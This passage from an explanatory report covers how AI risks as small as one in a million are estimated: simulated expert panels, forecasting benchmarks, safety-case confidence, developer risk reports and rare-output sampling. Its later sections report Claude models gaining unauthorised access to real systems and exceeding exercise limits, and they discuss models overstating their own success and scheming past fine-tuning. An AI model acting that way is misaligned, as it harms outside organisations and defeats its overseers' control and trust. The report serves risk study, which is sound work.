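The personas' estimates also varied less than the experts' did, which Murray and colleagues note could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. The model's estimates did not always rise with the AI's assumed ability. The prompt described the hardest task the attackers' AI could do and explained that it could do all the easier ones too, so a harder task should never have lowered the estimate, but for some parts of the attack it did. The estimates may have reflected how relevant each task was to the attack, or a more accurate judgment of difficulty than the researchers' ranking. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline.

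When Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware study with other models, the answers depended heavily on the model. Without AI, there were 10 groups of attackers. With the most capable AI, the median estimate was 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the human experts and 175 for Opus 4.1. Both models' explanations included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so a reader could not have told from them which number to trust.

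Feedback can also lead a panellist to abandon a correct answer. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay lose $550,000 on average. The organisers wanted an estimate based on the $550,000, but four of the five panellists in each model's panel started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. The fifth panellist in the Opus 4.1 panel started at $575,000. After the mediator reported that the others were far lower, it cut its estimate to $275,000 and wrote, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." Lorenz and Fritz found the problem in the models' reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, and every panellist then started within 6% of $550,000. Reconvening nine human experts to answer a reworded question would have been much harder.

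### Fifty experts from one small model

An earlier version of the method, from February 2025, used more personas and a weaker model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of GPT-4o-mini, which shared 40 professional roles such as economist and policy analyst. The researchers set the model to give unusually varied answers. They ran up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was a weighted average that favoured experts whose answers changed little between rounds, on the assumption that steadiness is a sign of reliability. However, this weighting also favours experts that keep their answers because they ignore good arguments.

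The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since resolved. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the Metaculus crowd, even though the crowd's final forecasts could draw on more than six months of later news. However, the panel's probabilities were also less extreme, so it may have gained calibration by losing some discrimination. A hundred questions are also far too few to test small probabilities, since by the rule of three they could support an upper limit of 3% at best.

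The researchers then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in a safety case for an AI system that criminals might use for cyberattacks. The panel put the chance that models scheme to get around fine-tuning at 19%, and the chance of each of the other seven flaws, such as serious attacks going undisclosed, at between 62% and 73%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, but a model that is wrong about cybersecurity could repeat its mistake just as consistently. Researchers could also use similar estimates to calculate confidence in the whole safety case.

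### Whether models match superforecasters

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o-mini. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best model on ForecastBench. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose results on the benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, agreed in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had probably caught up. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

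Cassi's system searches for current information, breaks questions into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models. Ordinary chatbots were further behind. In May 2026, they were still far below professional forecasters on Metaculus, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, rejected the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also questioned whether the AI systems forecast independently, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. The institute had warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts was becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

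In *The Copier Line*, the forum writer Dominus (2026) then compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each was significantly more accurate than the market when Dominus tested it alone. The forecasters had seen only a price from ten days earlier, but about three-quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard would have done at least as well by repeating that price.

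The best systems may well match superforecasters working alone on questions of this kind, but most entries add little or nothing to the market price. The superforecasters had answered only 57 market questions that had since resolved, so finding no difference is not strong evidence that the two are equally accurate.

The dispute has little bearing on one-in-a-million judgments, whoever is right. About half of the market questions had a price within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, but Brier scores on them are a poor test of very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million adds only about 0.0001 to their average Brier score, compared with the superforecasters' lead of 0.0173 over the market. A system that matched superforecasters perfectly would also reproduce their estimates of AI catastrophe, which nobody has been able to check.

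### From percentage points to one in a million

The average errors in Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark tests were about 5 percentage points, which is 50,000 times one in a million. A panel that answered 5% for every one-in-a-million risk would have a similar average error. The high correlations don't rule out errors like this, because they come from differences of tens of percentage points between weak and strong agents. The lowest success rate above zero in any of the three benchmarks was 0.1%, or one or two of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks.

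Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on measurable quantities as necessary for a reliable estimator, but not as proof that its other estimates are right. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models which predicted some facts in a dataset well often failed on another fact in the same dataset. If accuracy doesn't carry over within a single dataset, it may not carry over from estimates about hacking puzzles to estimates about catastrophes.

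Agreement within a panel of models is weak evidence too. In the ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points before feedback, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. Feedback reduced the gap between personas to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4. The choice of personas made little difference. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists in the malware study with five identical "superforecasters", the averages moved by 2 to 3 points.

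Five personas run on the same model are more like one expert answering five times than like five experts. Averaging their answers reduces the random variation between them, but any mistake in the underlying model remains. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging an estimate's uncertainty by the disagreement before feedback and the disagreement between models. Different models can still share mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text.

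### A test on rare structural failures

Direct tests of language models on events rarer than 1 in 1,000 are very hard to find. One is in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026), for which Jeon, Lee and colleagues wrote 20 problems about the failure of beams, columns and other structures. The true failure probabilities ranged from 21% to about 1 in 110 million, and six were below 1 in 1,000. The researchers asked Gemma 4, an open-weight model, to state each probability without tools and with its reasoning mode switched off.

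The median error was 77% of the true value, but this measure makes large underestimates look small, because even an answer of zero has an error of only 100%. For a containment structure with a failure probability of 1 in 24,000, the model's answer was more than 10,000 times too low. For a column with a failure probability of 1 in 250, it was almost nine times too high. The words "Running this simulation yields" preceded that answer, although the model had no way to run a simulation.

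The same model did much better as part of a system that wrote and ran code, and the median error fell to 4%. On the problem closest to one in a million, a structure with a failure probability of 1.3 in a million, the system's answer was about a third too low. Its answer for the rarest failure was still off by a factor of eight because it chose an unsuitable approximation method.

Each problem specified how the loads and strengths varied, so it had a definite answer. The problems therefore tested whether the model could calculate a small probability, not whether it could judge one from incomplete evidence. A stronger model with reasoning switched on might also do much better. There seems to be no comparable test of one-off judgments about events this rare. Researchers could build one from failure rates that companies have recorded but never published, so that the answers would not be in the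 models' training data.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

Some tests don't require anyone to know the outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask models several related questions and check whether the answers obey the rules of probability. For example, the chances of an event and of its opposite should add up to 100%, and the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A should equal the chance of both A and B. They use ten such rules and measure each violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the model.

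For an event and its opposite, let a be the model's probability for the event, and let b be one minus its probability for the opposite. A consistent model has a = b. The score is

−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Paleka and colleagues' consistency check fails a model that scores 0.01 or more, which is the score for giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The score is more sensitive near 0% and 100%, but not sensitive enough for extreme probabilities. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and gives "no catastrophe" 99.99%, which implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The two probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100, but the model passes with a score of about 0.00008. The model would fail only if its second answer implied a probability of about 1%, or 10,000 times the first. A check for extreme probabilities would have to use the ratio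 of the two probabilities instead.

On ordinary questions, models with fewer consistency violations generally had better Brier scores, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. But adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy certain rules did not make them more consistent with other rules or more accurate. Consistency checks are therefore useful mainly for finding bad forecasters, since a model that gives incompatible answers about a catastrophe must be wrong in at least one of them.

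### Estimating their own failures

A developer might also ask an AI system how often it will fail. Models tend to be too optimistic about this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

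*Blind Spots* (2026) found the same bias in newer models on tasks that involve operating a computer through text commands. The average predicted success rate was 13 to 38 percentage points too high on one benchmark and 15 to 41 points too high on a harder one. The models lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their performance fell.

Some models' stated confidence is almost useless even for ranking their answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined an on-device model whose stated confidence averaged about 99%. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 52% or 53% of the time, counting ties as half. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed was a much better way to find mistakes.

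These experiments concern ordinary mistakes, which happen often enough to count. They don't show how well a model can estimate its chance of doing something dangerous when that chance is one in a million per use, and there seems to be no published test of that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs as rare as one in a billion, but it estimates their probability from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model.

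## Small probabilities in AI safety cases and company risk reports

AI developers increasingly have to estimate the risks of their own systems. The European Union's AI Act has a Code of Practice for the most advanced models. Developers who sign it are asked to model how their systems could cause large-scale harm and to estimate the risk, according to Jackson and colleagues. The code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts disagree about what the state of the art is. It therefore gives little guidance on whether a panel's estimate of "one in a million" would be good enough.

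### Limits on harm, capability and risk

A complete limit on risk specifies how much harm counts, the highest acceptable probability of that harm, and the period it covers. Current rules usually leave out the probability. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This sets the size of the harm, but people could still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance is plausible.

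Companies' safety frameworks mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the danger also depends on who would use it and against what target. They prefer to compare an estimated risk with a limit set by a regulator or developer, and they cite a 2024 paper on such thresholds by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung. Jackson and colleagues describe a related proposal for assessing AI-enabled cyberattacks. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the ones it depends on, to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

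Setting a numerical limit is fairly easy. If a regulator would accept one catastrophe per century from a thousand AI systems, each system can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing one in a given year. The developer's safety case must then show that the system stays below that limit, which is much harder.

### Risk inside a claim and confidence in the claim

Suppose a safety case claims that a system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and reviewers are 95% confident that the claim is true. The one in a million is about the system, while the 95% is about how far the reviewers trust the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this confidence to trusting a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and whose predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20. Unlike the forecaster, reviewers of AI safety cases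 have almost no track record.

If reviewers are 95% confident in a claim that the risk is one in a million, the 5% chance that the claim is false is 50,000 times as large as the claimed risk, so the overall risk depends mainly on how dangerous the system is if the claim is false.

In some industries, developers can follow a standard instead of estimating this confidence themselves. For aircraft software, DO-178C sets how much checking each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves how much checking is enough.

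*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* calculates the confidence for a small part of a safety case, which argues that a model can't give criminals much help with cyberattacks. This part has seven components, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong. If the components are independent and each has probability c of being right, then 95% confidence in the whole requires

c⁷ = 0.95

c = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

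A simpler method is to add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 0.7% come to about 5%, so each component again needs about 99.3% confidence. According to the paper, this is likely to be very hard to achieve, especially for components that involve judgments about the future. A full safety case is also much longer. If it consisted of ten independent parts like this one, each with 95% confidence, the overall confidence would be about 60%.

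An overall doubt of one in a million leaves each component with

10⁻⁶ ÷ 7 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷

or about 1 in 7 million. By the rule of three, reviewers who wanted to check that they were this reliable would need about 21 million similar judgments without a mistake.

Independence matters less here than it does for safeguards. If a single mistake would undermine all seven components, the doubts about them overlap completely, and the doubt about each can be as high as one in a million. That is only seven times the limit that applies when the doubts don't overlap. Reviewers can allow a doubt of about 1 in 7,000 per component if they put the risk from a false claim at 1 in 1,000, but then they have to defend the 1 in 1,000 figure.

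### SaferAI's six steps

The same paper suggests that high confidence might be easier to reach if the probability is part of the argument itself. SaferAI's method, which Murray and colleagues developed for AI-assisted cyberattacks, works this way. Its analysts

1. choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method;
2. split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does;
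3. estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no help from AI;
4. choose indicators of what AI can do, such as scores on a hacking benchmark;
5. ask experts or language models how each quantity would change at a given score;
6. combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

For example, if ten groups each attempt 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed and each success costs $500,000, the yearly damage is

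10 × 50 × 0.02 × $500,000 = $5 million

Suppose the experts expect AI to double the number of groups and to raise both the attempts per group and the success rate by 50%. The damage then rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4.5, to $22.5 million.

Because the experts give ranges, the analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity and multiplies the values together. They use the results to estimate how likely different totals are, such as "a 10% chance of more than $50 million in damage".

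Murray and colleagues acknowledge that confidence falls quickly as an argument gets longer, but they think the simulation still supports overall claims with high confidence. That seems too optimistic, because the simulation relies entirely on what the experts believe. If their ranges are too narrow or they have overlooked a kind of attack, running it more times won't fix either problem.

Cyberattacks also suit SaferAI's method because they happen often enough to give analysts some data for the third step. SaferAI wants the method to work for loss of control over AI too, but analysts have no past cases from which to calculate a baseline, so nearly every number would have to come from elicitation.

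### Linked steps and missing scenarios

Jackson and colleagues discussed methods like this at a workshop with 22 experts. Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Multiplying the separate probabilities then underestimates the chance of a successful attack, the same mistake as ignoring common-cause failures.

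Analysts could estimate how the quantities are linked, but five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Each link would be another number to elicit, and probably a harder one. This is one reason many participants preferred simple models. They also worried that a very detailed model can look more accurate than its data allow.

Another problem is that analysts can model only a small selection of the possible scenarios. Participants thought that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on risk. If the probabilities of a developer's scenarios add up to one in a million, the developer can conclude only that the risk is at least that high, provided the individual estimates aren't too high. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe needs an upper bound. A lower bound is more useful for comparing safeguards, since a measure that blocks the largest known route to catastrophe is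 worth having even if other routes exist.

It's also hard to tell whether an AI risk model is accurate. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and developers build the models to help prevent them. The workshop suggested changing the inputs to see how much the result moves, as a partial substitute for such records. Sometimes the conclusion changes a lot within the plausible range of inputs, and a model whose result barely changes can still be wrong.

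Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of elicitation partly as a response to tests that don't measure the inputs used in risk models. They are also uneasy about asking language models to estimate those inputs, because a capable model might detect that it is helping to assess systems like itself, which could bias its answers.

### How Anthropic states its conclusions

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, mostly describes its risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and called it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) used almost the same words for sabotage by AI models. In August, the company raised its rating for misalignment, meaning that models pursue aims their developers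 didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

A reader can't tell whether this change means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. In February, Anthropic gave a number for the size of the harm it had in mind, such as a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but not for the probability that its models would cause such an increase. It still concluded that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", which depends on that probability. Many people would call both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 "very low", although the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand.

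Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more detailed argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four lines of support for this claim. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the actual training each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

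Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to these phrases, but a reader can try some. Suppose that someone who started at even odds would end up at 20% after seeing only one of the "unlikely" lines of evidence, and at 40% after seeing only one of the "somewhat unlikely" ones. Those are odds of 1 to 4 and 2 to 3. If the four lines are independent, the combined odds are

1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36

which is a probability of about 2.7% and fits "very unlikely" quite well. Anthropic also considers it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment. If that means 60%, the remaining risk is about 1%. The real figure could be much lower, because a misaligned model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. But getting from 1% to one in a million takes another factor of 10,000, and phrases like these are too vague to show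 whether the evidence supplies it.

### What METR's reviewers found

METR, an organisation that tests AI models and assesses their risks, has reviewed several parts of these reports. METR (2026) examined the February argument about automated research, the danger that AI speeds up science and technology faster than society can cope with. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", partly because of a survey, also a form of elicitation, that asked its staff how they used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found it difficult to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the absence of public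 reports of such automation suggested that the model wasn't capable of it.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to a similar conclusion about the August misalignment argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

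Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. This is probably the most serious criticism of the rating as evidence. If Anthropic would have written "low" whether or not its models were dangerous, the rating is no more informative than a panel's estimate that stays at "one in a million" after every test. Jurkovic and colleagues' own reason for agreeing with the rating will also get weaker as models become more capable.

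METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more internal data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but disagreed about whether it was time to act, because they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about loss of control are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Replacing "low" with "one in a million" would make a claim more precise, but outsiders still couldn't check it without the evidence behind it.

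### Tests that were connected to the internet

Developers often test how well a model can hack by putting it in a simulated network with its usual safeguards switched off. These tests are safe as long as the network is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which it wasn't. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

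A simple risk estimate for such a test multiplies the chance that the model attacks something by the chance that the isolation fails. The first number is close to 1 because the model is supposed to attack, so nearly all of the safety comes from the isolation. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are also an example of one condition undermining many trials at once. A hundred runs without an incident on the same badly configured system are not independent checks.

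Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main model in the February risk report. Anthropic therefore didn't know about it when it rated the risk of sabotage in February. The evidence behind the rating was less complete than it looked, though the incident doesn't prove the rating wrong, since a break-in during a test is far from a catastrophe.

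The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Four incidents in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, and three in the original 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000. A company could truthfully quote either figure, but neither is the probability that Claude attacks a real system when it has the chance, because the larger search included many transcripts from ordinary tests and training, and only about 2% of all those searched looked suspicious enough for a second check.

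A separate case gives some idea of how high that probability can be. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate, about 1 in 5, is far higher than one in a million, although no isolation failed in these tests and the figures apply to one model on one task with its cyber safeguards off.

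Anthropic blamed both sets of incidents on poor operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the company had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models. But it didn't know that the models in the four misconfigured tests could reach real systems.

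Another safeguard had a gap that went unnoticed for even longer. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous requests, and changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. An estimate that assumes a filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests is a hundred times too low for any kind of request the filter doesn't check.

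### The case for writing down a weak estimate

Murray and colleagues think that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it shows how a capability could lead to harm and which steps the harm depends on. Adding numbers makes mistakes easier to notice. If a model predicts that AI will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and the losses stay the same, its makers know something is wrong. If they had only predicted a "significant" increase, they could argue about what they meant. Checking predictions this way works well for cybercrime, which causes measurable losses every year, but much less well for an event with a probability of one in a million.

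Estimates can also help when nobody trusts their absolute size. Jackson and colleagues note that two models may give very different figures for total damage and still agree on which safeguards would reduce it most. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* finds that confidence is difficult to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case. It recommends that developers prioritize doubts for investigation by how likely each one is to be justified, how much it would reduce confidence in the conclusion, and how much work it would take to resolve.

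In the hacking tests, for example, suppose the developer had guessed that the isolation would fail in 1 of 1,000 tests and that monitoring would then miss an attack 1 time in 10. If the model always attacks, the chance of harm would be 1 in 10,000 per test. Even if both guesses were poor, a reviewer could see from them that safety depends entirely on the isolation and the monitoring, not on the model behaving well. The reviewer could then ask somebody to check whether the test machines could reach the internet, which is an easy way to test an important assumption.

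A developer who was sure of the isolation might instead have put the probability of its failure at one in a million and looked no further. Such a low estimate can discourage people from making the check that would have exposed the mistake, so it helps only if reviewers can see the individual assumptions and are free to challenge them. Reviewers don't always need numbers to do that. Jurkovic and colleagues criticised Anthropic's monitoring and identified limited capabilities as the main reason for the low risk without using probabilities. With even rough numbers for each assumption, they could also have estimated how much the risk would rise with a more capable model.

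## Measuring rare AI failures instead of asking about them

Developers can estimate some of the small probabilities in a safety case without asking a panel. If a computer can recognise a failure in a model's output, researchers can sometimes estimate how often it happens even if it never appears in an ordinary test. Rare failures matter because people use these systems so much. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a response with a probability of one in a million would appear about 2,500 times a day. Ordinary sampling would take about three million failure-free trials to support an upper limit of one in a million.

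Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in a setting where they could check the answers. They used very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how likely a random input was to make the model output a particular token (a word or piece of a word). The inputs were strings of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and gave each estimation method a budget of roughly 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

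### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer only when a prompt contains three particular words, each of which appears independently in 1 of 100 prompts. The probability of failure is one in a million. A tester who suspects these words generates prompts in which each appears half the time, so about 1 in 8 prompts contains all three. Each failure then gets a weight that reflects how much rarer such a prompt is in real use:

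weight = real probability ÷ altered probability = (0.01 ÷ 0.5)³ = 0.000008

In 800 of these prompts, the tester should see about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of

100 × 0.000008 ÷ 800 = 0.000001

Chance would typically move this estimate by about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 100 million prompts to be as precise.

This works only if the tester suspects the right words. Suppose another word, which appears in 1 of 100,000 prompts, causes the failure by itself. The true probability is then about 11 in a million, but there is a 99% chance that none of the 800 prompts contains that word. In that case the tester would still report one in a million and see no sign of the error. Statisticians call the method unbiased because its average over many repetitions is correct. Here the average is correct only because about one run in a thousand would give an estimate of nearly 1%.

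Wu and Hilton automated the search for suspicious inputs in two ways. The first method used the model's gradients, which show roughly how changing an input token would affect the target's score, to make tokens that raise the score more common at each position separately. The second took a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score. The random walk can find tokens that matter only in combination.

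### Activation extrapolation

Some failures may be too well hidden for any search to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the hash's probability is easy because hashes behave like random numbers.

Activation extrapolation applies the same idea to a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output. Researchers fit a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce, then calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region where the failure would occur, without having to find an input that causes it.

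The more successful version splits each input's activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of these combinations that would make the model output the target. Suppose the failure requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs in 1 of 1,000 inputs. The sample will contain about 65 of each, enough to estimate a probability of one in a million even if no single input has both.

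That calculation is correct only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still take extreme values together. Common-cause failures create the same problem in fault trees. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples with this method, its accuracy improved but then levelled off below that of importance sampling, because more samples can't correct a false assumption of independence.

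The table shows typical errors, converted from the squared errors on a logarithmic scale that Wu and Hilton report. A factor of 5 means an estimate was typically five times too high or too low.

| Method | Typical error, one-layer model | Typical error, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | Factor of 13 | Factor of 14 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12 |
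| Extrapolation by recombining activations | Factor of 7 | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | Factor of 4 | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | Factor of 6 | Factor of 5 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three model sizes. An error of a factor of 5 is small for probabilities this low, but these figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, and those probabilities would be unknown outside an experiment.

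### From single tokens to whole responses

Developers worry about harmful answers rather than single tokens, and a harmful answer can take countless forms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on another attempt.

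Sampling many answers to each request can reveal far more failures than sampling only one. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most likely next word, each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, so a test with one such answer per request would have rated them equally safe. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

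Angell and colleagues avoid making 10,000 attempts by creating an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. They collect answers from the copy, use an AI judge to pick out the harmful ones, and weight each by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the copy's. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than the brute-force method, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates are below one in a million, and 10,000 attempts are far too few to check those.

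The wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none meant to trick the target model. For one question about spreading prejudice, rewording raised the estimated probability that Llama would answer harmfully from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A company that quoted the first figure as the model's failure rate would badly underestimate how often it fails for users who word the question differently.

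### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences between queries to forecast the most dangerous one in a deployment. They measure each test query's chance of producing the bad behaviour and look at how quickly the highest chances rise. In a test of 1,000 queries, about 1 in 100 has a chance at least as high as the tenth-highest, and about 1 in 1,000 has a chance as high as the highest. Let Q(n) be the chance that one query in n exceeds. For the most dangerous queries, they assume that

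−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ

and fit the constants c and k to the ten highest chances in the test. On a suitable scale this is a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing the bad behaviour, although no query in the test had much more than a 1 in 10,000 chance.

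Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations they tried, including much smaller tests, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About 34% of all forecasts were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the worst ten, was too low 72% of the time, apparently because typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

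Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, perhaps partly because they left out substances for which the model's chance of a bad answer was already high or too low to measure.

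A deployment can be dangerous even if no single query is especially dangerous, because small chances of a bad answer add up over many queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in the whole deployment. When they started from 1,000 queries, their forecasts were off by about 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

### Queries that the test leaves out

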